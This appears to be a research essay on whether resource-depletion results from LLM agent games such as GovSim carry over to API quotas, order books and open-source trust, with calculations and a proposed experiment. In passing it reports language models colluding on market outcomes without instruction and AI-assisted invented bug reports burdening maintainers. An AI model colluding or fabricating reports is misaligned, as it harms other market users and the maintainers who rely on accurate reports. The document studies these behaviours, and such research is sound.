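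Two days after announcing the new policy, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the project had received hundreds of reports in recent months, all made with some help from AI. They were typically accurate, and worthless ones had practically disappeared since spring. Yet many curl users still believed that invented reports were flooding the project, and some urged him to ignore anything an AI had touched. These users don't read the reports, so they haven't seen the accurate ones that changed the maintainers' minds.

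Even invited reports can use up a team's time. In November Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counts five as real vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and only four as no problem. He passed them on to the team over several days to lessen the impact. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and he was wondering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

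By late 2026, curl had only partly reopened. Its disclosure policy still rules out rewards. This could reflect lingering distrust of the people rewards attract, but it could just as easily reflect the workload, since a team that can't keep up with unpaid reports has no reason to pay for more.

### What other projects closed

Google took a similar step on 1 October 2026, when it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under its reward programme for open-source software. According to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, Google blamed a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of them invalid. The pause affects careful researchers as well as careless ones, much like the logins that some small websites use against crawlers. It was still in force in early December, and Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

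This looks more like lost trust than curl's later restrictions do, although reading invalid reports takes time too. Bad reports may have persisted at Google after they had vanished from curl because Google was still offering money when the flood came and curl wasn't. The closure has the same weakness as the cutoff in the model. If reporters' tools improve this winter, Google won't see the improvement through this channel. It can see it elsewhere, because it still takes reports about the software supply chain and directs researchers to its other programmes.

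Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, stopped paying rewards for a different reason. Its statement, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, explains that the money came from an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, which had itself paused. Node.js still accepts reports. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts*, HackerOne, which runs the fund, said that AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them. Neither Node.js nor HackerOne complained of bad faith in these statements, and the problem underlying the loss of funding was a shortage of people to do repairs.

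Projects have also restricted pull requests, the code changes that outsiders propose. Chiang cites a website that lists the AI policies of 221 large or widely used projects. As of 20 November, 24 of these projects banned AI-generated contributions, and most of the others accepted AI-assisted work with conditions, such as disclosure or review by a person. In Chiang's view, these limits mostly protect maintainers' time, and projects shouldn't mistake them for security. The attackers behind the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, two well-known cases of malicious code in open-source software, released the code through accounts that were already trusted.

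The time problem has some technical remedies. At curl, no person looks at a pull request until it has passed all 200 of the project's automated test jobs, and Stenberg says pull requests haven't been a problem there. Like Winfree and McCluskey's minimum standard, these tests keep out the worst contributions without anyone having to know who sent them. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests by late June. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how its maintainers responded by putting agents to work on the backlog. More reviewing capacity can shorten a queue, but it doesn't help a maintainer judge whether a stranger means well.

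Neil (2026) takes up that second worry in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*. Neil, who maintains open-source software, calls successful contributions "a kind of currency" because recruiters look at them. Making them used to take effort. Now someone can ask a model to choose a project, find a fault in it and propose a fix, without ever having used the software. Neil suspects that a substantial share of recent contributions are made this way, but accepts that some people are genuinely interested. This is one maintainer's impression, but it describes a loss of trust that more reviewing time wouldn't repair. If a good record no longer shows that a contributor cares about the work, an honest newcomer will find it harder to stand out from the group.

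GitHub has nevertheless built its newest controls around such records. Chiang reports that since June, maintainers have been able to cap how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. In October GitHub let them exempt people who have already had a certain number accepted by that project, or whose accounts have reached a certain age. A newcomer can earn the first exemption by submitting good work, because the cap still allows some pull requests. The second depends only on the account's age, so this form of trust refills with time even if the owner does nothing.

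Neither route exists at tldraw and Flue, two projects that refuse all pull requests from outsiders. One reason, MacManus wrote in September, is that the requests are usually AI-generated. But the maintainers also prefer to have their own agents write the changes, so they might still refuse outsiders' pull requests even if they trusted them and had time to review their work.

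## What does the same behaviour do under each refill rule?

Fishers, traders and people who report software flaws behave differently, and the resources they share refill differently. When one resource collapses and another recovers, it is hard to tell whether behaviour or the refill rule caused the difference. A calculation can separate the two effects by keeping the behaviour the same and changing only the rule.

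The forest game of Willis and colleagues has a simple behaviour that can be held constant across refill rules. A fraction c of the agents takes one share each and the rest take two, which leaves cS/2 of a stock S. When c is 0.8, the agents take 60% of the stock, whatever its size, and leave 40%.

Starting from a full stock of 100, such a group takes 60 units and leaves 40. The five rules then give different results:

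- **Doubling** turns the 40 into 80. The next stock is always 2 × 0.4S = 0.8S, so it shrinks by a fifth every round. After 14 rounds it is 100 × 0.8¹⁴ = 4.4, below GovSim's limit of 5.
- **Logistic regrowth** with r = 2 adds 2 × 40 × (1 − 0.4) = 48, which makes 88. The stock keeps falling, but more and more slowly, and settles at 62.5. At that level the group leaves 25, and 2 × 25 × 0.75 = 37.5 grow back.
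- **A clock reset** every round brings the stock back to 100.
- **A constant refill** of 50 makes 90, then 86, then 84.4. The stock settles where S = 0.4S + 50, at 83.3.
- **A refill of half the gap** adds half of the missing 60, which makes 70. The stock also settles at 62.5, where the group leaves 25 and half of the missing 75 comes back.

The table gives the level at which the stock settles and the total the group takes in 20 rounds. The doubling stock counts as lost once it falls below 5.

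| Refill rule | Stock, c = 1 | Take, c = 1 | Stock, c = 0.8 | Take, c = 0.8 | Stock, c = 0 | Take, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 100 | 1,000 | Lost | 287 | Lost | 100 |
| Logistic regrowth, r = 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 62.5 | 835 | Lost | 100 |
| Clock reset | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,200 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Constant refill of 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 83.3 | 1,017 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Half the gap | 66.7 | 689 | 62.5 | 778 | 50 | 1,050 |

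When everyone takes two shares (c = 0), the breeding stocks are empty after one round. The others keep supplying 100, 50 and 50 units a round. The comparison favours the reset because it can add 100 units at once, while every other rule adds at most 50. If everyone took two shares from a pool of 50 that reset every round, it would supply 1,000 units in 20 rounds, about as much as the constant refill.

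Restraint increases the total take only in the breeding stocks. Under the constant refill, the total hardly depends on behaviour, because a greedy group gains only the 50 units that a careful one would leave at the end. Where half the gap refills, a greedy group takes more in total because an emptier stock refills by more.

With c at 0.8, the logistic stock and the stock that refills by half the gap both settle at 62.5 units and yield 37.5 units a round, so an observer could easily confuse them. If c rises to 0.9, the yield rises to 47.5 in the logistic stock but falls to 35.5 in the half-gap stock. If everyone takes two shares just once, the logistic stock is gone for good, while the half-gap stock is back to 50 units in the next round. A steady record of stock and catch is therefore not enough to tell whether users should hold back.

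### GovSim's lake with a monthly reset

In GovSim's worst runs, the five agents caught all 100 tons in the first month and nothing in the other eleven. Piatti and colleagues define efficiency as the year's catch divided by 600 tons (twelve sustainable catches of 50), capped at 100%, so these runs score 100/600, or 16.7%.

If somebody restocked the lake to 100 tons every month and the worst groups in the study went on emptying it, each group would catch 1,200 tons in a year. That is twice the sustainable 600, so its efficiency score would be 100%. The lake would also survive all twelve months by GovSim's definition.

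A careful group that caught 50 tons a month would also score 100%, so the efficiency formula could no longer distinguish careful groups from reckless ones. The benchmark would have to change, because with a monthly reset the sustainable catch is the whole 100 tons. Measured against 1,200 tons a year, the careful group would score only 50%.

A reset would not make the catch fairer. Llama-3-8B's agents and Llama-3-70B's agents both scored 16.7% for efficiency. But on a scale where 100 means that everyone caught the same amount, the Llama-3-8B groups averaged 57.3 and the Llama-3-70B groups 90.7. If each agent took the same share every month, all the catches would be twelve times as large and the equality scores would stay where they are. (They would rise if a different agent came out ahead each month.)

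### The energy reserve with a constant inflow

At the slowest regrowth setting that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested, four households needed 11 kWh a round from a reserve that could regrow by at most 9.17 kWh. Suppose instead that 9.17 kWh flowed in every round, however much was left, and that the households drew 11 kWh whenever they could. The calculation ignores wear and anything the households contribute.

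The reserve starts with 30 kWh and loses 1.83 kWh a round, so it runs out in round 17. After that, the inflow still covers 9.17 of the 11 kWh, leaving a lasting shortfall of about 17%, or a little under half a kilowatt-hour per household each night.

With logistic regrowth and the same fixed demand, the reserve runs out in round 10 and then supplies nothing. Over 24 rounds, the households get 250 kWh from the constant inflow and 102 kWh from the logistic reserve. The logistic reserve lasted longer in the experiment, where households could also contribute or cut back.

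If they had drawn 9.17 kWh a round from the start, they would have received 220 kWh under either rule, with 30 still in the reserve at the end. This small saving more than doubles what they get from the logistic reserve, but with a constant inflow it only leaves 30 kWh for later. Real solar output would vary from day to day, so a careful household might still want to save those 30 kWh for itself and its neighbours in case of a cloudy week, though doing so would not affect how much energy the panels deliver.

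### Would the agents behave the same way?

The calculation holds behaviour fixed to isolate the effect of the refill rule, so the totals in the table are not forecasts. Agents that know their pool will be full again next round have no reason to leave 40 units in it, and the calculation can't predict what they would do.

This objection doesn't affect the finding about permanent collapse, though. The worst agents can do is take everything, which the c = 0 column already covers. Under a reset, a constant refill or a refill of the gap, the stock comes back whatever they do. But in the doubling lake, a group that starts from a full stock and holds c at any fixed value below 1 eventually loses the stock.

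How much agents take, and who gets it, does depend on how they respond to the rule. Willis and colleagues ran their forest strategies through every possible history of play in a seven-round game with four players. The strategies written for the good of the group called for restraint 67% of the time when GPT-5.4 Mini wrote them, 51% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did and 33% when Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did. The selfish strategies called for it between 12% and 28% of the time. These strategies respond mainly to the remaining stock, and a pool that resets every round always looks full. Under that rule, the selfish Claude strategies that cut heavily at first and held back later might never hold back.

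Experiments with people suggest that changing the refill rule changes some behaviour, though not always as theory predicts. Herr, Gardner and Walker (1995), in *Appropriation Externalities in the Commons*, had students order units of a good that became a cent more expensive with each unit the group ordered, much as pumping groundwater makes further pumping more expensive. In one version, the price went back to a cent every round. In the other, it carried over from one round to the next for ten rounds. The second version is like an aquifer that never refills, so the experiment compares a reset with no refill at all.

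In theory, two self-interested players earn 94% of the best possible total when the price resets and 76% when it carries over. The theory predicts that players in the carry-over version will race for the cheap units, ordering about 34 each in the first round and none by the seventh, although they would earn the most together by ordering six each in every round. Students in the carry-over version earned close to the predicted amount. Students in the reset version earned well below it, though they improved with experience. The reset helped less than predicted because people competed too hard even when the price would reset by the next round. Only six series of games used each two-player version, so this is suggestive at most.

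In a laboratory experiment, Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni (2016) compared pollution that builds up with pollution that does its damage at once and disappears. On average, people cooperated no less when it built up, but cooperation seemed to decline once a lot had accumulated. In *Mobile Flows, Storage, and Self-Organized Institutions for Governing Common-Pool Resources*, Schlager, Blomquist and Tang (1994) found that users of real fisheries, irrigation systems and groundwater pursue different strategies depending on whether the resource moves and whether it can be stored. So the average level of overuse under one refill rule might hold under another, but it would be unwise to count on that, especially when the stock is much fuller or emptier than in the experiment.

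### Four features that decide what carries over

The calculations point to four features of a real resource that matter when somebody cites a fishing game as a warning about it.

Whether a stock can refill from zero determines whether one bad round can deplete it permanently. If an empty stock refills, the permanent collapses seen in the games would not happen, however the agents behave.

Advice to conserve also depends on whether restraint today raises tomorrow's supply, even if the incentive to grab is the same everywhere. The warning in GovSim's universalization sentence that the stock will shrink next month would be false in a pool that resets.

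Somebody may also control the refill. The calculations treat the 50 units a round as fixed, but a company sets an API quota and other traders supply market depth. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish appropriation problems (how much users take) from provision problems (who creates and maintains the resource). The fishing games test only appropriation, because the fish breed without anyone's help.

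The last feature is the speed of refill relative to how often agents decide. A resource that always refills can still be nearly empty at almost every decision if agents decide much more often than it refills. If the reset came only every tenth round, agents with c at 0.8 would leave 40 units after one round, 16 after two and 6.4 after three, while the doubling lake would still hold 51.2 after three. If agents decided ten times as often, a constant refill would bring 5 units per decision instead of 50, and the stock would settle at 8.3 instead of 83.3.

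| Resource | Refill when empty | Does restraint raise later supply? | Who controls the refill | Time to refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim's lake | None | Yes, each ton left becomes two | Nobody | Months |
| API limit per minute | Starts at once | No, though some unused requests keep | The provider | About a minute |
| Monthly API spending cap | Full on the first of the month | No | The provider | Up to a month |
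| Order book | Fastest when empty, if traders stay | No | Other traders | Seconds or minutes, but months after some crashes |
| Trust in a group | None once outsiders stop dealing with it | Yes, if members refrain from abuse | The outsiders | Many encounters |

### API quotas

Agents can exhaust a quota, but that doesn't destroy it, because it still resets. But if an hour-long job reaches Anthropic's monthly spending cap early in the month, the reset comes too late to help, and the agent running the job is as badly off as a fisher at an empty lake.

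Holding back can even reduce how much an organisation is allowed to use later, which doesn't happen with fish stocks. Anthropic also applies ramp limits, which cap how fast an organisation's use of a model can grow. The limit is the organisation's highest recent use per minute plus a fixed step, so it rises with heavy use and falls after a quiet period, though never below a starting amount. An organisation whose agents conserve all morning may get errors if they all start work at noon.

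Unequal shares carry over to quotas more readily than depletion does, and resets can make the inequality last. In the version of Borah's game with a king, suppose the other three agents take $15 each from the $120 pool and the king then takes the remaining $75. Under the doubling rule, the empty pool stays empty and the king gets nothing more. If the pool instead reset every round, the king could keep taking 62.5% of it indefinitely. A program that reaches a shared quota just after every reset could have a similar advantage.

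Agents can also settle into different roles when capacity renews every round. Mori and Johnson classified 154 agents from their experiments as aggressive (27%), conservative (25%) or opportunistic (48%). Some of this variation came from the prompts, which told certain agents to be cautious and others to be optimistic.

The effect of group size partly carries over to quotas. A quota has no equivalent of the standing forest that rewarded small groups of cooperators in the game of Willis and colleagues. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) presents a theoretical model that also depends on regrowth. The resource level falls as the number of greedy populations grows, but it need not reach zero as long as one responsible population restores the resource faster than the others extract it. Users can't restore a quota this way, and they don't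 need to because it resets.

Crowding gets worse in larger groups even with a reset. In the game that Herr and colleagues designed, going from two players to five lowers the predicted efficiency from 94% to 79%, although the price starts afresh each round. The effect of group size depends heavily on whether capacity grows with the group. If a system can serve half its agents, and each makes a request with a probability of one half, four agents overload it 31% of the time and 64 agents overload it 45% of the time. But the larger group's overloads are smaller relative to capacity, because demand typically varies by four requests around a capacity of 32, compared with one request around a capacity of two in the small group.

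This holds only if the agents decide independently. Johnson attributes the overloads in his experiments to the size of the blocs of agents that move together. Seven agents in blocs of three, three and one contribute 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 to a measure of how much demand varies, whereas a single bloc of seven contributes 49. A large group of agents running on one model could act as a single bloc.

Communication helps when a resource resets as well as when it regrows. In GovSim, where the resource regrows, the four models that survived most often overused it by 22% more when they could not talk. Most of their conversations settled on a limit that the stock could sustain. The classic evidence for people comes from games in which every round started afresh. According to Mestelman et al. (2014), the main thesis of that work is that non-binding talk may be enough for users to manage a commons efficiently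 without an outside regulator. With a quota that resets, however, agents mostly have to agree on who goes when, and the 22% figure doesn't show how much talking would help with that.

Sharing information without dividing up the work can slow a group down. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent in a group of 16 one job and a choice of two servers, one able to process six jobs a round and the other two. When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all 12 groups moved together. All 16 agents chose the larger server, the ten whose jobs were rejected all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all went back. When the counts were hidden, rejected agents mostly tried the larger server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

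The same counts helped a lot after a breakdown, because they showed agents that a server was working again. In one set of tests with Claude Haiku 5.5, they cut missed deadlines from 74% to 20%. Ezaki and colleagues also gave agents numbers without saying what to do with them. In two models, giving each member of a group a different number spread the requests across the servers and got more jobs done than giving them all the same number. Agents that share a quota may therefore need a reason to act differently from one another more than they need to learn restraint.

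### Market liquidity

A large buyer can use up the offers nearest the current price in an order book, but this does not cause the permanent collapse seen in the games, because new offers arrive fastest when the gap is widest. A market can still stay thin if its suppliers decide to offer less, which is a problem of provision.

Under the rule that refills half the gap, buyers may be able to do little when suppliers cut capacity. With c at 0.8 and a capacity of 100, the buyers take 37.5 units a round. If suppliers become nervous and halve the capacity to 50, the stock settles at 31.25 and the buyers take 18.75. If all the buyers then hold back and take one share each, the stock rises only to 33.3 and their total take falls to 16.7.

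In an order book, unequal shares become unequal prices. The fastest trader arrives first and gets a better price, and the next one pays more until the book refills. The fishing games provide little evidence about speed because their agents usually submit their catches at the same time.

Group size might have the opposite effect in a market from the one it has in a fishery, because an extra trader can supply offers as well as accept them, while an extra fisher only takes fish. More agents could make a market deeper, unless they all run on similar models and withdraw at the same time.

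The finding about communication carries over least. Fishers who agree to take less protect the lake, which later benefits everyone, but market makers who agreed to offer less or widen their spreads would make trading more expensive for everybody else. Language models could plausibly do this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite market experiments in which the models coordinated on collusive outcomes or divided up a market without explicit instructions to do so.

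### Trust

Trust in a group has more in common with the lake than a quota or an order book does. Good conduct today makes people more willing to deal with the group tomorrow, and once outsiders have stopped dealing with it, trust may stay low even if the abuse has ended. Trust could therefore collapse permanently, as the fish stock can, but the lake doesn't show how quickly, because ordinary use doesn't deplete trust. Overfishing also may not predict deception, since an agent that takes 20 tons of fish might never deceive anyone, and one that fishes sustainably might still send a maintainer invented bug reports.

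Group size matters for trust for much the same reason as it did in the forest, where one defector among four did far more damage than one among 64. In the simple trust model, trust settles near 0.23 if one member in four is always abusive, and near 0.86 if one in 64 is. Because trust barely falls in the larger group, the abuser keeps profiting from it, and others have more reason to copy the abuse. Once many do, trust falls for everyone. This pattern doesn't depend on the model's exact numbers.

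Shares are unequal from the start, because the abuser keeps the gain while the whole group falls under suspicion. The greedy newcomer in GovSim is a partial parallel. It reduced the equality score of GPT-4o's groups from 94.4 to 71.7. The other agents could sometimes persuade the newcomer to take less, because the simulation publishes every agent's catch.

Growers who share a label might manage something similar if they can inspect each other's fruit. Strangers who send reports to an open-source project usually don't know one another and may never see who sent the worthless ones, so they have nobody to persuade. The fishing games' encouraging result about communication probably doesn't hold for a group like this.

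## How could one test whether a collapse finding carries over?

In the published experiments, the refill rule and the story usually change together. Fish stocks regrow by breeding, while API capacity comes back on a schedule. If a model exhausts the fish in a lake but not an API quota, it might be responding to the refill rule or to what it has read about overfishing. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the same models the same task under four refill rules, and describing each rule once as a lake and once as an API.

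Suppose five agents share a stock that starts full, at 100 units. Each has work that needs 12 units a round for 12 rounds, and earns a point for every unit it uses. They know the refill rule and the current stock, but they can't talk to each other.

| Refill rule | Lake story | API story |
|---|---|---|
| Regrowth | The remaining fish double each round, up to 100 tons | The provider doubles whatever the team left unspent, up to 100 credits |
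| Reset | A hatchery refills the lake to 100 tons every second round | The provider restores 100 credits every second round |
| Constant refill | The hatchery adds 50 tons a round, up to 100 | The provider adds 50 credits a round, up to 100 |
| Refill proportional to the gap | The hatchery replaces half of the missing fish each round | The provider restores half of the missing credits each round |

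Both stories should explain the rule using the same sentence structure and worked examples. Each agent should also calculate a few future stock levels before play begins, so that nobody mistakes a misunderstanding of the rule for greed.

Some of these versions are odd, since no provider is likely to double what a team leaves unspent, but they help separate the effect of the story from the effect of the refill rule. If agents run down the doubling allowance as fast as the doubling lake, the fishing story had little to do with the collapse. If they hold back in a lake that a hatchery refills no matter how many fish they leave, they are probably following the familiar story and ignoring the rule.

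A game's story can greatly affect the outcome. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim's three games 50 times each with one model and no communication. The arithmetic is the same in all three, but with a plain prompt the lake lasted 5.6 months on average, the pasture 2.6 and the river 1.4. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates, from reconstructed published rates rather than new games, that describing a game as sharing among friends instead of as business raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points.

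In one counter-example, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game as a community project and found no significant change in the models' core behaviour. But this is weak evidence that stories don't matter, because the retelling was run only once, and in that run free-riding by one of the two models, o1-mini, fell from 69% to 46%.

Smaller details of the prompt can also spoil the comparison. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave seven models a single decision about how much to take from a commons, with a number already filled in. Choices shifted towards that number, but in the same model the effect could be strong under one wording and almost absent under another. If the API story displays a default request size, the lake story therefore needs to display a default amount too. Payoffs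 should also be presented the same way in both stories, because *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that showing them as numbers shifts models somewhat towards self-interested play.

Each story also needs more than one wording. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and rewrote an agent's description from plain prose into a bullet list with the same meaning. Cooperation changed by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2 and by about one point in DeepSeek-V3.2. An experimenter could write four wordings of each story and check whether the differences between refill rules appear in all of them.

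### Equal stock or equal supply?

Ideally, every version would have the same opening stock, the same supply for users who hold back, and the same demand relative to that supply. A lake that starts full at 100 units, and whose remaining stock doubles after each round, can supply 50 units a round indefinitely. A pool that resets to 100 every round matches the lake's opening stock but supplies twice as much. A pool that resets to 50 matches the supply but starts with half the stock. A pool that resets to 100 every second round matches the opening stock and the average supply, but two rounds' supply arrives at once, and the agents may find little left in the second round.

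This choice can decide the result. Suppose all five agents request 12 units each in every round, whatever the stock, and split what is left equally when it can't cover their requests. Together they request 720 units over the game. The last column shows the most a planner could obtain for them if the planner knew the rule and the length of the game.

| Refill rule | Units received | Demand unmet | Planner's best |
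|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 160 | 78% | 625 |
| Reset to 100 every round | 720 | 0% | 720 |
| Reset to 50 every round | 600 | 17% | 600 |
| Reset to 100 every second round | 600 | 17% | 600 |
| Constant refill of 50 | 650 | 10% | 650 |
| Half the gap | 625 | 13% | 625 |

When supply is equal, a sixth of the demand goes unmet under the reset as well. A reader who compared only the first two rows, where supply differs, would wrongly conclude that a reset eliminates shortage.

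The planner's figures help interpret that sixth. In every row except the first, no planner could do better than agents who just ask for 12, so those agents fall short because the resource is scarce, and restraint wouldn't help. In the lake, agents who ask for 12 lose almost three quarters of what they could have had.

It seems best to match how much the resource supplies when users show restraint, because a difference in supply can easily be mistaken for a difference in behavior. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also set demand relative to supply, and their scarcest setting had the same ratio as a demand of 60 units to a supply of 50 here.

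### Finding the rule of a real resource

Applying the results to a real resource would require knowing how it refills. One test is to leave 10 units on one occasion and 40 on another, then compare the stock a round after each. The difference would be 60 units if the stock doubles, 30 if it gains a constant 50 units, 15 if half the gap to capacity refills, and zero if the stock resets.

Many providers send quota figures with each response. Agyemang and colleagues' program reads them from headers such as "anthropic-ratelimit-requests-remaining" and "retry-after". A tester could use up most of an allowance, then send a small request every few seconds and plot the number remaining. A steady climb suggests a token bucket, and a sudden jump suggests a fixed window.

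Colleagues who use the same allowance during the test will distort the curve. Some services, including the local model server Ollama, send no such headers. Where headers are available, they show only what the limiter will accept, which may be more than the servers can handle. To see slower changes in the size of the allowance, the tester would have to save the provider's published limits over months.

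For a market, one can measure how much is on offer within a fixed distance of the price before a large trade, then again a second, a minute, an hour and a day after it. This amount also varies without large trades, so the test needs comparison periods that have none. As in the Paris data, the timing of large orders can make recovery look easier than it is. Some offers also disappear before anyone can accept them. A record that stopped after an hour would have missed the months of thin trading that followed October 2025.

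Trust is the hardest of the three to measure. One could compare the share of outsiders' contributions that a project accepts before and after an abuse, but that share also depends on how much time is available for review and on the quality of the work, which changed sharply at curl. If a project stops taking contributions, it has no acceptance rate to measure, even though its distrust may be greatest then.

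A cleaner test would show the same contributions under familiar and unfamiliar names to maintainers who had agreed to take part. This would separate the effect of trust in the contributor from the effect of the contribution's quality, but it would take up reviewing time, which these projects are short of.

### What to measure instead of survival

GovSim reports survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-usage, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses all five. Under a reset, survival time and survival rate cannot distinguish between groups because every group survives, as in the restocked lake, and over-usage must be measured against a different limit.

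Unmet demand is a usable measure under every rule, provided it counts both what agents gave up and what the resource failed to supply. In the energy experiment's slowest-regrowth setting, Grok's households depleted their reserve more than Gemini's did but bought about 11 kWh less from the grid, so a measure based only on grid purchases would count going without electricity as success.

Wasted work needs a separate measure, because a partly finished job can be worth nothing. Suppose each job takes two rounds and fails unless it gets 12 units in each. If the agents start as many jobs as they can, and any shortage is again shared equally, the results over twelve rounds are quite different from the unit counts above.

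| Refill rule | Jobs finished if all five always start | Jobs finished if four work at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 5 | 24 |
| Reset to 100 every second round | 0 | 24 |
| Constant refill of 50 | 10 | 24 |
| Half the gap | 5 | 24 |

The pool that resets lasts the whole game, but its users finish no jobs. They take 60 units in the first round of each window, which leaves 40 for the second, and 8 units each is too few to finish a job. The lake's users each finish one job before the fish run out. So a group that overcommits can do worse with a resource that always resets than with one that can run out.

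The result depends on how a shortage is divided among the agents. If the pool served agents in order of arrival, three of the five would finish in each window. The energy reserve cut every request by the same proportion, whereas *Kant-Q* hands out the last fish one ton at a time to randomly chosen agents. All versions of the experiment should use the same method, preferably the one used for the real resource.

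Two-round jobs are also the better choice for the experiment, because under every refill rule a group then gains by letting one member wait. With single units of work, agents who share a resetting pool can hardly do anything wrong, so the experiment could find no harm from overuse there.

The number of finished jobs is more informative than the time taken. In the tests by Agyemang and colleagues, uncoordinated agents stopped sooner than scheduled ones, mainly because most of the uncoordinated agents had failed. Tokens used by failed agents are a better measure of the loss.

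Time to recover is the number of rounds the stock takes to return to, say, 90% of capacity after everyone stops harvesting. It is infinite for an empty lake that refills by doubling. The recovery time when agents carry on as before is also worth recording, since a real team seldom stops altogether.

The test should measure inequality over the whole game. If the agents take turns waiting, their shares differ in every round but their totals are nearly equal by the end.

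The last measure is how far a group falls short of the best possible plan. *Kant-Q* reduces GovSim's lake to 11 states and eight catch sizes, and the game here would also be small enough for a computer to find the best plan exactly. But the best plan can have one agent wait while another starts, whereas identical agents that can't talk may all wait or all start. In the resetting pool, the best such agents could do by starting at random with the same probability is about 2.7 jobs per window, or 16 in the game. A group that finishes 15 jobs has therefore done reasonably well, even though the best plan would finish 24.

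Willis and colleagues report welfare efficiency, which makes different games easier to compare, but a score of zero means different things under different rules. In their forest it comes from cutting everything at once, while in a pool of single-unit work it would come from nobody using anything. Reporting the number of jobs beside any percentage would be safer.

### Simulated people and real agents

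Even a well-matched game may be a poor guide to a real deployment. In an earlier Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent that is greedy in a stylised prisoner's dilemma would also be greedy in a complex negotiation over resources. They warn that simulations often limit the available actions, run for too short a time and give agents unusually tidy information. All three problems apply to the experiment proposed here.

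They recommend testing in stages, first in a simulation, then in a sealed-off copy of the real system, then in a small pilot, and finally in deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous stage, the organisation should find out why before going further. For an API, the second stage could run the actual coding agents on real tasks behind a private rate limiter.

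Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for what the simulation leaves out. This is sensible for rare failures of the same kind, but it can't correct for a simulation that uses the wrong refill rule. GPT-4o's groups failed in 47% of GovSim's runs. A safety factor of three would raise this to an impossible 141%, even though a quota that the provider keeps restoring never collapses permanently.

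A different doubt applies to simulations in which models stand in for people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, June 2026) repeated a large prisoner's dilemma experiment with language models in place of the human participants. As with people, the models' cooperation fell after the first rounds and then levelled off. On a grid of 625 players, the models cooperated 29% of the time on average, compared with 37% for people.

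The simulated players matched people much less closely as individuals. Cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and only 7 among the simulated players, who also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. The group averages agree partly because the researchers tried nine models and continued with the one that came closest to the human data.

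This seems to be a common weakness. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half explicitly checked how much behaviour varied. Most of those that did found less variety than among people. Where variety is too low, Wu, Peng and colleagues would limit conclusions to broad patterns in the group.

A company that wants ten agents to share a quota needs to know what those agents will do, not whether people would do the same. If the agents are too alike, the experiment should preserve that similarity because it is part of the deployment. Johnson also makes this distinction, presenting his models as the real subjects of study rather than as simulated humans.

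The company must then test the agents it will deploy, with the same model version, instructions, tools and memory. Reid and colleagues regard an agent with a new tool or a reworded prompt as effectively a different agent. An experiment on trust can raise both questions, because the agents that send bug reports may be real while a model that plays the maintainer stands in for a person.

### A small version of the experiment

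Four refill rules, two stories and three models make 24 combinations. Running each combination 20 times, five times per wording, would produce 480 runs and 28,800 individual decisions.

The sample size is still 480, because the run is the unit of analysis. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that in their own experiment, agents in one run act on the same stock, and each round depends on the last. Counting all 60 decisions in a run as independent would make the results look far more certain than they are.

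In the energy experiment's scarcest setting, two of the three models had standard deviations of about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the share of the 24 jobs that get finished varies about as much, twenty runs per combination would usually detect a difference of ten percentage points, and ten runs would usually detect one of about fourteen. A short pilot should check this assumption. If results differ widely between wordings, adding wordings will help more than adding runs.

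GovSim and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* both use five runs, which is too few for a yes-or-no outcome such as survival. A group that survives only 55% of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of surviving all five.

The experiment will probably itself run on a rate-limited API. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), one exploratory model hit rate limits so persistently that it failed to produce a valid decision 20 times, and the researchers excluded those rounds. In the proposed experiment, a missing decision would change the stock in every later round, so the experimenter should discard the whole run and repeat it.

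The experimenter could test whether behaviour carries over by recording how often agents start a job at each stock level in the doubling lake, then replaying those rates under the other rules. This predicts how many jobs each group would finish if the rule made no difference to its decisions. The replay works only for stock levels that the lake groups reached, but every version starts at 100 units, so the first round always allows a direct comparison.

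If the API groups with a reset finish within ten percentage points of the prediction, and the margin of error also lies within that range, this would be evidence that the behaviour carries over. If they also finish far fewer than 16 jobs, it would be evidence that the overuse carries over too. If they reach 16 or more when the replay predicts almost none, the lake was a bad guide to the quota. A margin of error wide enough to include both possibilities would support neither conclusion.

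The remaining versions help explain the result. If the lake groups with a reset also do well, the agents are responding to the rule. If only the API groups do well, the story probably matters more than the rule, and a warning based on fish may not apply even to an API allowance that regrows.

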